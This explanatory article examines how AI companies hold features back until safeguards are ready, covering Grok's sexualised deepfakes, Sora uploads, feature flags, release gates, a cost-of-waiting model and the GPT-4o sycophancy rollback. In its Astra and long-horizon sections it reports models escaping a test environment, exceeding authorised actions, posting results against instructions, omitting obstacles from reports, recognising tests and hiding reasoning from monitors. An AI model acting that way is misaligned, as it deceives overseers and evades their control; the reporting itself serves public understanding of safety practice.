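# Holding back AI product features until their safeguards are ready, and whether companies keep to it

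## What it means to hold a feature until its safeguards are ready

Companies that sell AI products sometimes build a feature but keep it switched off, for everyone or for some users, until a stated safeguard is ready. This decision is a *hold*. A *feature* is one thing a product lets its users do, such as edit a photo or talk aloud with a chatbot. The company can switch it on or off without withdrawing the product. A *safeguard* is a measure that lowers the feature's risk, such as a filter, an age check, a parental control, a consent step or a monitoring system.

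### One feature, three orders of release

Several AI products have let users upload a photograph of a real person and make a new image or video from it. People use this feature to retouch a portrait or put a friend in a short film. It can also be used to make deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures of real people. Sexual deepfakes made without the person's consent are a particular concern. Companies have released the feature and its safeguards in three different orders.

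In 2022, OpenAI held back a feature of its image generator DALL-E 2 until it had safeguards in place. DALL-E 2 at first rejected uploads that contained realistic faces. In September the company began to accept them and, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022), told users that it had built "new detection and response techniques" against misuse. When a company builds the safeguards first, nobody outside it uses the feature without them. However, the feature comes out later, and the company has to predict from its own tests how people will misuse it.

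Two years later OpenAI chose a *staged release* for uploads of people to Sora, its video generator. In a staged release, a company gives a feature to a small group first and widens access as results come in. OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *Sora is here* (2024), that these uploads would be "limited at launch" and that more users would get them "as we refine our deepfake mitigations". A small group of early testers had the feature from the start. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), a safety document that accompanied the launch, describes this "likeness pilot". Staff would monitor the testers' use closely and adjust the safeguards as they learned, and the testers could not upload pictures of minors. With this approach, the company improves the safeguards while some people are already using the feature. Those early users accept some risk in exchange for access, but the people in their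 photographs may know nothing about it.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released first and repaired afterwards. Its chatbot Grok has an account on the social network X, and users could ask that account to alter a photograph and post the result publicly. Interest took off on 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days to 8 January, against 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated conservatively that 1.8 million of them showed sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, arrived at more than three million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children. Its figure for children is the less certain one, since it extrapolates from 101 such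 images in a sample of 20,000.

X added safeguards in stages, first restricting image creation to paying users on 8 January. The following week it announced a block, for all users, on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests to put people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The block also did not cover Grok's own app and website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform.

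A company can add safeguards before releasing one feature of a product and after releasing another. When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025, it again restricted uploads that showed a photorealistic person, according to the *Sora 2 System Card*. In March 2026, it announced in *Creating with Sora safely* that it was allowing these uploads under new conditions: users had to attest that the people pictured had consented, the videos passed through stricter filters than other Sora videos of people, and shared copies always carried a watermark. (The company closed Sora altogether about five weeks later.) For historical figures, however, OpenAI added guardrails after release. *OpenAI Announces New “Guardrails” for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures* (Graves, 2025) reported that it did so in October 2025 after a backlash, notably from the estate of Martin Luther King Jr.

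The wording of a hold also affects whether outsiders can tell if the company kept to it. OpenAI's phrase "as we refine our deepfake mitigations" does not specify how well the mitigations must work before release. Outsiders can see that new safeguards came with the feature in 2026, but they cannot tell whether these were the ones OpenAI had been waiting for.

### The feature and the model behind it

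A model is the trained system that generates text, pictures or video. A product is the software around the model, and it controls which requests reach the model and which results reach the user. A company can therefore turn on some of a model's features and leave others off.

Sora 2 is a clear case. On its launch day, users could record their own likeness, which OpenAI called a "cameo", and let friends put it in their videos. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reports that the owner of a cameo received a notice when somebody used it and could delete the video. Users could not upload a photo of a friend and animate it. Sora 2 could depict a particular person convincingly, which both features require, but the photo upload did not yet have a consent step like the cameo's.

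Grok's repair showed a weakness in this separation. Restricting one part of a product leaves the model's ability intact, so users may still reach it another way.

Companies also hold back whole models. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Holding back a model delays everything it would have offered. Holding back one feature costs the company much less because it can still sell the rest of the product.

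### How a feature flag works

Developers usually switch a feature on and off with a *feature flag*, a setting in running software that controls the feature for chosen users without anyone installing new code. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017) is the standard account of the technique.

Programmers write the feature and install it with the rest of the product. They add a check where the feature would begin, and the new code runs only if a setting called a flag is on. While the flag is off, the software does what it did before, and users cannot reach the feature even though its code is on the company's machines.

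Each time a user reaches the fork, the software looks up a rule and checks it against that user's data. The rule can refer to country, age group or paying status. It can also admit a percentage of users, often by simple arithmetic on account numbers. For example, admitting only account numbers divisible by 100 lets in the same one percent of accounts each time. Engineers call such a trial group a canary. arc42's *Feature Toggles*, a reference page for software designers, gives 5, 25 and 100 percent as typical steps.

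A rule for photo uploads might read, in plain words:

> An account can upload photographs of people if its holder is 18 or over, has a paid subscription and lives outside the European Economic Area, and if the account is among the chosen 5%. Everyone else sees a message that the feature is not available.

Staff can edit such a rule from a control panel, and the change can take effect within minutes. Raising the number from 5 to 25 widens a staged release. Setting it to zero holds back a feature that hasn't launched. Doing so after launch is a *rollback*, which means withdrawing a released feature or returning to an earlier version.

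The invented rule is close to real ones. OpenAI sold the first version of Sora only to adult subscribers, and not in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. In *Sora not allowing image with 'people'*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, a customer who tried to upload a picture of a person quoted the refusal, which said the account "does not currently support creating videos with uploaded media containing people". *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes how X combined several such conditions when it repaired Grok. X limited image creation to subscribers, to deter anonymous abuse, and blocked the generation of images of real people in underwear only in countries where such images are illegal.

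AI companies rely heavily on flags. OpenAI bought Statsig, whose software manages them, and wrote in *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* that the platform already had "a central role in how we ship". When Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool Claude Code in March 2026, readers found dozens of flags for capabilities that seemed complete but had not shipped, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026).

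Those dormant capabilities are holds only if the company has decided to tie their release to a safeguard. A team may also leave a flag off because the code is unfinished, the marketing campaign starts next month or the servers are overloaded, all of which Hodgson discusses. The flag's setting looks the same in each case. Outsiders usually learn that a feature is being held for a safeguard only if the company announces it.

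### What a release gate contains

A *release gate* is the check that a feature must pass before the company switches it on. A complete gate has five parts, which can be illustrated with the filter for pictures of minors described in OpenAI's December 2024 system card for Sora, although OpenAI did not make two of the parts public.

| Part | What it settles | Sora's filter for minors |
|---|---|---|
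| Hazard | The harm that release could cause | Videos made from photographs of real children |
| Safeguard | The measure against that harm | Software that estimates whether a person in an upload is under 18, so that Sora can refuse it |
| Test | How the company checks the safeguard | 4,974 images of real and fictitious children and adults |
| Threshold | The score that is good enough | None published |
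| Decider | The person or body that approves or refuses | None named |

The filter recognised 1,555 of the 1,589 pictures of real children and missed 34, or about one in 47. It also took 36 of 1,370 real adults for children. Other layers stood behind it, among them a scan of the finished video and human review, so one in 47 was not the rate at which harmful videos would have got through. Still, a reader of the card cannot tell whether 34 misses counted as a pass by a wide margin, a narrow pass or a failure that somebody decided to accept. A threshold answers that, provided the company fixes it before seeing the score. (Some software teams do this with an error budget, an allowance of failures that they agree on in advance.)

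A *blocking evaluation* is a test whose failure stops a launch. With other tests, the company records the result and may launch anyway. OpenAI drew this distinction in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its account of a ChatGPT update that it had to withdraw. The case concerns a model update rather than a single feature, but few companies have described a launch decision so openly. At the time, OpenAI's blocking evaluations dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users. The company also tested for hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) and deception, but used those results "more to track overall progress".

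OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the new version felt slightly off, but the standard measurements looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version and the company compared their reactions. OpenAI gave more weight to these results and completed the release on 25 April 2025. By Sunday the 27th it saw that the model was behaving badly, and on Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company had to keep the service stable while it swapped models.

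In the table's terms, OpenAI had identified the hazard but had no test or threshold for it, and whoever decided on the launch was free to overrule the testers' doubts. The company later called the launch "the wrong call" and committed to blocking launches over such behaviour, even if the decision is based on qualitative impressions and A/B tests look good.

### Where the pressure comes from

Holding back a feature costs money, and companies face pressure to release it for several reasons, including announced dates. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Launches Sora Video Generator for All Users* described "12 Days of Shipmas", a run of product releases in December 2024 during which OpenAI launched Sora. With a public schedule like this, a safeguard that is a week late can disrupt the plan. Holding back a single feature eases this pressure, since OpenAI could release Sora during the series while most Sora users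 waited for photo uploads.

A company that holds back a feature alone may lose users to rivals that do not. Axios' *With OpenAI's Sora, the AI video flood is here* (2024) noted at the launch that OpenAI's competitors were also moving fast in video. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, faced the same problem with whole models in September 2026, when he raised with staff the idea of a voluntary safety pause together with other laboratories. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, observed that competitors may find it difficult to agree.

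Targets for usage and revenue also push companies to release features early. On 6 January 2026, while the Grok images were spreading, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history and did not mention the images. Two days later X limited image creation to subscribers, which sharply reduced the number of pictures but also gave people a reason to pay. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, argues that the company chose to remove Grok's guardrails or never build them, for the sake of "speed, edginess, and market value". She also cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. The report is consistent with her interpretation of the company's motives but does not prove it. Users also push for fewer restrictions. The customer who could not upload people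 to Sora called the restriction ridiculous and complained that OpenAI's own promotional videos were full of people.

Counting how often companies keep to the safeguard-first order under this pressure requires a rule for classifying how holds end. In a *kept hold*, the company releases the feature only after the stated safeguard is in place, and in a *broken hold*, it releases the feature without that safeguard or with a weaker one. Explaining why some holds last is harder, because a company can also keep a feature off for reasons unrelated to safety, such as high running costs or weak demand, while still describing the delay as caution.

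## The view that safeguards must come before release

Some people in the AI industry and in research think a company should keep a feature off until its safeguard works, even if the feature is finished and customers are asking for it. OpenAI has endorsed this principle for whole models. *Path to Astra* (2026), its notice about a model it had slowed down, calls for "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described the aim more exactly. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, she argued that laboratories need "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a delay of fixed length.

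Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone debates whether safeguards must come before release. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Baronchelli said that nobody asks whether "a carmaker should release a vehicle knowing that its brakes sometimes fail".

The main argument for this view is that some harms cannot be undone. A company can withdraw a feature within hours, but it cannot take back what people have already done or learned with it. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety document for the version of GPT-4 that interprets images, warned that users could find "the location of individuals who do not wish their location to be known". A stalker who used the feature to learn which city somebody lives in would still know it after the company switched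 the feature off.

People can also misuse a feature faster than a company can fix it. Based on figures from Conger and colleagues, Grok produced about 20,000 pictures an hour during the surge, including about 8,000 sexualised images of women. X took eight days to impose its first restriction.

Finally, a company can require a safeguard more easily before people depend on a feature, because adding one later means taking something away from people who have built habits around it. Microsoft could rework Recall, which records what appears on a Windows user's screen, before most customers had it. A company that starts strictly can also relax its safeguards later, which users mostly welcome. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards at launch "to create more friction than we ultimately intend" and planned to ease them. In 2023 it had likewise called its refusals to draw conclusions about people in photographs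 a conservative approach, and hoped to relax them in low-risk cases.

### A model of the cost of waiting

These reasons for waiting have to outweigh the good the feature would do in the meantime. To compare them, suppose a feature is ready today and its safeguard will be ready in T weeks. Each week of use brings a benefit b. Without the safeguard, each week also brings a harm h, and early release carries an expected irreversible loss L, which counts once. Benefits, harms and losses are measured in the same unit, so a 3% chance of losing 1,000 units makes L equal to 30.

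After week T the feature and the safeguard are both in place, whatever the company chose at the start. Only the wait matters, then. Early release gains bT and costs L + hT, so holding is right when

**L + hT > bT**

Suppose that releasing a feature without its safeguard brings a benefit of b = 10 and a harm of h = 4 each week, plus a one-time irreversible loss of L = 30. Holding the feature back gives up a net benefit of 6 a week but avoids the loss of 30, so holding is right if the safeguard will take up to five weeks (30 divided by 6). If it will take longer, early release does more good than harm, even counting the irreversible loss. In general, the break-even point is L/(b − h) weeks. When h is larger than b, the company should hold the feature back however long the safeguard takes.

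If L is zero, the condition becomes hT > bT, and T cancels to leave h > b. A feature that does more harm than good each week should stay off however long the safeguard takes, and one that does more good than harm should come out at once. The length of the wait changes only how much is lost if the decision is wrong. A company that defends a hold by saying the safeguard is only a few weeks away is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that something irreversible is at stake.

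L is also the hardest quantity to estimate, and it doesn't include every irreversible harm. The model counts L once, which suits a loss that comes with the release itself, such as the spread of a dangerous method that can't be made secret again. Other irreversible harms accumulate steadily. If a face-identification feature would expose a few more people to stalkers each week, those cases belong in h, and the length of the wait again doesn't affect the result.

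The model so far includes benefits and harms to everyone. A company may bear only part of the weekly harm, h, because many of the people in abusive images are not its customers and few of them will sue. If it bears a quarter of h but counts all of b and L, its break-even point falls from 5 weeks to about 3.3.

| Wait | Benefit given up (bT) | Loss avoided, whole public (L + hT) | Loss avoided, company (L + hT/4) | Best for the public | Best for the company |
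|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 20 | 38 | 32 | Hold | Hold |
| 4 weeks | 40 | 46 | 34 | Hold | Release |
| 8 weeks | 80 | 62 | 38 | Release | Release |

The public and the company disagree about the four-week wait. When L is zero, they disagree over a wider range of h, because the public would want a hold whenever h exceeds 10, while the company would hold only when h exceeds 40.

This result assumes that the company collects the whole benefit, but in practice users keep some of it. With L at zero, a company holds less often than the public would want only if its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefit. That seems true of a subscription image generator whose victims are strangers. If a feature earns little and exposes the company to lawsuits, the company may hold for too long.

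The model also leaves out competitors. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but it withdrew the commitment in February 2026. According to the revised policy, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Competitors would cause part of h anyway, so a hold avoids less harm than it seems to. This applies to some features more than others. People refused by one image editor can find another, but few competitors could have matched Grok's ability to post the result straight to a large social network.

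### Image input and the naming of faces

Image input was the first major ChatGPT feature that OpenAI held back in this way. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 with vision in 2022. In March 2023, it released GPT-4 to the public for text only and gave a few outside users access to the vision version. It released image input broadly in late September, about six months later.

The system card lists the safeguards OpenAI added in the meantime. The model was meant to refuse to identify people in photographs, guess sensitive traits such as age or race, or draw conclusions the picture could not support, such as a woman's job. OpenAI tested the first refusal with pictures of celebrities, members of Congress, and its own employees, who stood in for private individuals. The model refused more than 98% of the time, and OpenAI reported reducing the rate of correct identifications to zero.

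Another safeguard covered forbidden requests that users typed, captured in a screenshot and uploaded as an image, which filters for typed text would miss. OpenAI added software that reads text inside images and passes it to the usual filters. Its internal target was a 100% refusal rate on a set of such screenshots, and the combined system reached it. OpenAI did not publish a numerical threshold for Sora's filter for minors a year later.

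Other results were weaker. The model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice, so about one in 36 got through, and it recognised some hate symbols but missed others. OpenAI released the feature with these gaps and described them openly, so it evidently required the main safeguards to work but did not require every known problem to be solved.

The hold on image input counts as kept because the feature was released with the safeguards the card describes. By 2026 image input was routine, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers vision under one heading among the ordinary safety tests.

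The restriction on naming faces lasted longer. In 2023 OpenAI publicly asked whether a model should identify even a public figure such as Alan Turing, and it named no safeguard that would settle the question. In April 2025, according to the o3 system card, the company was still testing whether that model refused to identify people. A restriction with no stated end condition is closer to an open-ended ban than to a hold, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company has kept it.

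### Two voice features

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated Advanced Voice Mode, which let people talk with ChatGPT in near-natural conversation. Willison (2024), in *ChatGPT in “4o” mode is not running the new features yet*, recorded a message in the iPhone app promising paying users a first test version "in the coming weeks". OpenAI postponed the test on 25 June, just before it was due to begin, saying it needed "one more month to reach our bar to launch" (9to5Google, 2024).

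The safeguard OpenAI named was an improvement in the model's ability to "detect and refuse certain content". In the same statement, OpenAI said it was also still working on the user experience and on the computing infrastructure needed for millions of simultaneous conversations. An outsider cannot tell which of the three caused the month's delay. OODAloop reported that a wider release in the autumn would also depend on internal checks of safety and reliability. BNN Bloomberg described the delay as a possible setback for a company trying to stay ahead of a growing number of rivals.

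OpenAI began the test on 30 July and opened the feature to most paying subscribers from 24 September, so it roughly met both of its revised dates. In August it published a system card for GPT-4o, the underlying model, that gave some detail about what "certain content" meant. The system was to speak only in preset voices and refuse to identify people from recordings of their speech. A separate program was to stop it if it drifted into another voice. By 2026 spoken conversation was an ordinary part of ChatGPT. OpenAI probably did hold the feature back until its safeguards were ready, although its June wording was too vague to prove it.

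In March 2024, OpenAI announced Voice Engine, a voice cloning tool, and said the tool could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. It gave a small group of partners access and set no date for a general release. OpenAI argued that any broad release of such technology should come with a check that the original speaker had knowingly supplied the voice and a list that blocks imitations of prominent people. It also urged banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity.

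OpenAI could build the first two of these measures itself, but it could not make banks change their security. When part of a safeguard depends on others, the company cannot predict T, and the hold may continue indefinitely. A year after the announcement, OpenAI had still not opened the tool to the public. Its status in 2026 is uncertain.

### A comparison with whole models: Astra in 2026

OpenAI's most prominent holds of 2026 concerned models. In August the company told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. Critical is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on which protections dangerous abilities require. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until suitable safeguards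 were in place.

OpenAI also had reason to be cautious because some of its other models had escaped a test environment in July and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August under stricter security rules.

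On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level but judged its new safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra did not try in any.

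The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating material out of its written reasoning, which makes Astra harder to monitor.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI also withheld the model's strongest cyber functions from most users at release. A small group of testers had them first, and OpenAI planned to extend them later through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive security work.

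OpenAI had planned to put the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model, because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, also spoke of high levels of deception.

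Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra to its paying customers (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported progress on the first of the two faults, saying that the new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had.

The results were worse on the second fault. According to the system card's summary, discussed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that reduce these omissions. It had also found that the model was easier to trick into giving forbidden answers, and it partly solved this problem by adjusting the refusals. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower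 Astra API Rates* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the launch came with stricter cyber safeguards.

Outside testers caught one weakness before the launch. SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, received early access on 26 October. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes what happened when the testers used a version without the separate filters that normally surround the model. They asked it for help in evading biological screening, and it rarely refused. After they reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. (With the full set of safeguards on, the model had refused throughout.)

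The sequence is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a planned launch for safety, but weaker evidence of the standard a model must meet before release. Inaccurate reporting helped to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with a similar known weakness. The second fault may have been much milder, or OpenAI may have considered the Codex instructions an adequate remedy, but outsiders cannot tell without a published threshold.

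### The people who wait

One objection to the safeguard-first view is that waiting also harms people. The model represents them only as b, but in 2023 they included many blind people. Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for visually impaired people, used GPT-4 with vision to describe photographs from a user's phone. When the tool was first announced, The Decoder reported that wider access would follow in the coming months. Nearly 200 people tested it from March until early August. By September there were 16,000 testers, who asked for an average of 25,000 descriptions a day, but about 97% of Be My Eyes' roughly 500,000 blind and low-vision users were still waiting.

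Many testers asked for descriptions of faces, including their own, but even they did not always get them. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) explained that OpenAI's system might blur faces or leave them out for privacy reasons, and called this "frustrating and disappointing" for people who wanted only what a sighted person sees by looking around. One tester had written to thank the developers for descriptions of family members, including some who had died.

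Defenders of the hold can reply, in part, that blind users would also have borne some of the harm. Testers found that the model made basic errors with complete confidence, and one reported that the model had invented a menu item. A similar error about an allergen or a prescription could injure someone who cannot check the label. The developers made such errors rarer and milder during the pilot, but Be My Eyes still told people not to rely on the tool for medicines or crossing the street.

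That answer does not cover faces, where the person at risk is usually the one in the picture. A better response there is to hold back less of the feature. Be My Eyes separated describing a face from identifying the person. A blind user can learn that a man is smiling and has a grey beard without learning his name, and most of the danger comes from revealing the name. OpenAI accepted the distinction and said it was designing safeguards that would let Be My Eyes describe people without naming them. Dividing a feature this way reduces the benefits lost during a hold, because b then includes only the benefits of the part that stays off.

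The face descriptions also show how a company may hold a feature back for too long. Describing faces for blind users probably earned OpenAI little, while errors or privacy complaints could have harmed it considerably. That gives a firm reason to be more cautious than its users or the public would want. Security researchers could have made a similar complaint in 2026. OpenAI conceded that Astra's extra checks could slow or stop legitimate defensive work, and the flaws a tool would have found stay open for as long as defenders lack it.

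A company can reduce these drawbacks by making exceptions for the people who need a feature most, as OpenAI did for Be My Eyes and for its security testers. In 2023 OpenAI asked whether visually impaired people should receive special consideration on issues such as face identification, but left the question open. A company that makes exceptions must check who qualifies, and that check is itself a safeguard that can be late or unreliable. OpenAI had this problem again with ChatGPT's adult mode, which depended on telling adults from children.

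## The view that staged release teaches what testing cannot

A company that waits for a safeguard has to know which safeguard the feature needs. Supporters of staged release doubt that anyone can know this in advance. They argue that people use a product in ways no tester thinks of, so a company learns the most about a feature's faults from a small first release.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its version of this idea *iterative deployment*. It releases a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and uses its experience with each to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AI progress came in one sudden jump, developers would get no practice beforehand and should treat even modest systems with great caution. OpenAI took this cautious approach when it at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of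 misuse. It now thinks progress is continuous, so the current system is the best preparation for the next, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Programmers who practise continuous delivery, which means releasing software in small and frequent steps, make a similar argument about ordinary bugs. If a team changes one thing and errors rise an hour later, it knows where to look, and it can undo the change for the few users who had it. (Research on delivery speed and stability has examined whether such teams really have fewer failures.)

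The argument has grown stronger as laboratory tests of AI have become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss dangerous abilities before release. According to Mowshowitz's list of OpenAI's highlights for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind will not reveal how it behaves when it doesn't recognise one.

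OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a recent example. The company had let some of its staff use a model that works alone for long periods. The model sometimes worked around restrictions at which earlier models had stopped, and OpenAI's tests had not caught this. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. When it replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor, so it restored limited access.

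Even this small trial had an effect that OpenAI could not undo. The model posted a research result on a public website against its instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but several outsiders had already seen the method and later used it. The result was harmless, but another trial among employees could leak something harmful in the same way.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objects to where the doctrine places the burden of proof. As Fortune (2025) reported, he argues that OpenAI's statement inclines the company to release models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. On his reading, OpenAI would release a model when the evidence is thin, whereas a company that puts safeguards first would wait. Evidence is also more likely to be thin under the doctrine, because the company relies on release to produce much of the evidence that could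 justify holding back.

OpenAI expects that some future risks may be unacceptable even given the benefits. It says it may then test in secure settings, restrict a system to trusted users, or release tools that an AI has developed instead of the AI itself. Its statement does not specify how much evidence of danger would lead it to take these steps.

### The arithmetic of a trial

Suppose a harm occurs in a share p of conversations. The chance that a single conversation is free of it is 1 − p. If conversations are independent of one another, the chance that all of n conversations are free of it is (1 − p)^n. The probability that a trial contains at least one case is therefore

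**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If p, the chance that a conversation contains a case, is 1 in 10,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations has about a 63% chance of containing at least one case, and a trial of 30,000 has about a 95% chance. As a rule of thumb, a trial needs about 3/p conversations to reach 95%.

If a fault causes harm in one of every 10,000 conversations, a trial of 30,000 conversations would include three harmful ones on average. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation a week, the same fault would cause about 50,000 harmful conversations in the first week of a full release. This difference in harm is the best argument for a small first stage, at least when the alternative is releasing to everyone at once.

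The comparison with laboratory testing is less one-sided. A test of 1,000 typical conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including the fault, but testers can look for a harm deliberately, which makes it far more common in their conversations than in ordinary ones. Laboratory tests are therefore good at finding harms that somebody has thought of, and trials are better at finding the rest.

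The formula gives the chance that a harm occurs in the trial. The company learns from it only if someone recognises it. If people recognise a share d of the harmful conversations, p in the formula becomes p × d, and the results change a great deal:

| Share of cases that someone recognises | Chance of noticing at least one in 30,000 conversations | Conversations needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
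| All | 95% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 26% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| None | 0% | No number is enough |

Harms can also be concentrated in a few users, so that conversations are not independent. Suppose one user in 5,000 is vulnerable to a certain harm, and it occurs in half of that person's conversations. The overall rate is again 1 in 10,000 conversations. If 1,000 people have 30 conversations each, the trial contains 30,000 conversations but has only about an 18% chance of including a vulnerable user. To detect harms like this, the company needs more people in its trial, because more conversations from the same people hardly help.

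Finally, a fault may only make an existing problem more common. A single case then proves little, because the old version produced such cases too. If the rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000, testers would need about 235,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, by a standard sample-size calculation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

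OpenAI's withdrawn ChatGPT update is a good test of the view because the company first tried the update on a small group. The results were misleading, and OpenAI explained in some detail why.

GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI had issued five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since May 2024. To make an update, the company first trains the model on ideal answers that people have written. The model then writes its own answers, OpenAI scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

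The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse.

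Before the launch, the update did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and conversational style. It also did well in the A/B test, where OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, which of two answers users preferred, and how much they used the product. OpenAI had not asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was putting automated tests and A/B results ahead of these testers' doubts.

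The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), which quickly reduced much of the effect. It then started a rollback that took a day.

OpenAI said the update validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected reports from users. In one, a user told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." These are individual reports, and OpenAI has not published how often such replies occurred.

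Real use did reveal a fault that the tests had missed, and it took only a few days. But it was use by everyone that revealed it, and the small trial had pointed the other way. A larger trial would probably not have helped. The flattery was common enough for OpenAI to see it within days of the launch, so the A/B test very likely contained many examples. The trouble was recognition. The test measured approval, and people often approve of flattery. OpenAI had also just trained the update on thumbs ratings, so a good score on thumbs ratings was weak evidence that the training had gone well. In the terms of the table above, d was close to zero. (User ratings would also miss most harm to people outside the conversation, such as the women in Grok's edited images.)

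The length of the trial also matters. In its first statement, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A trial of a few days cannot show whether a user will come to depend on a flattering chatbot over several months.

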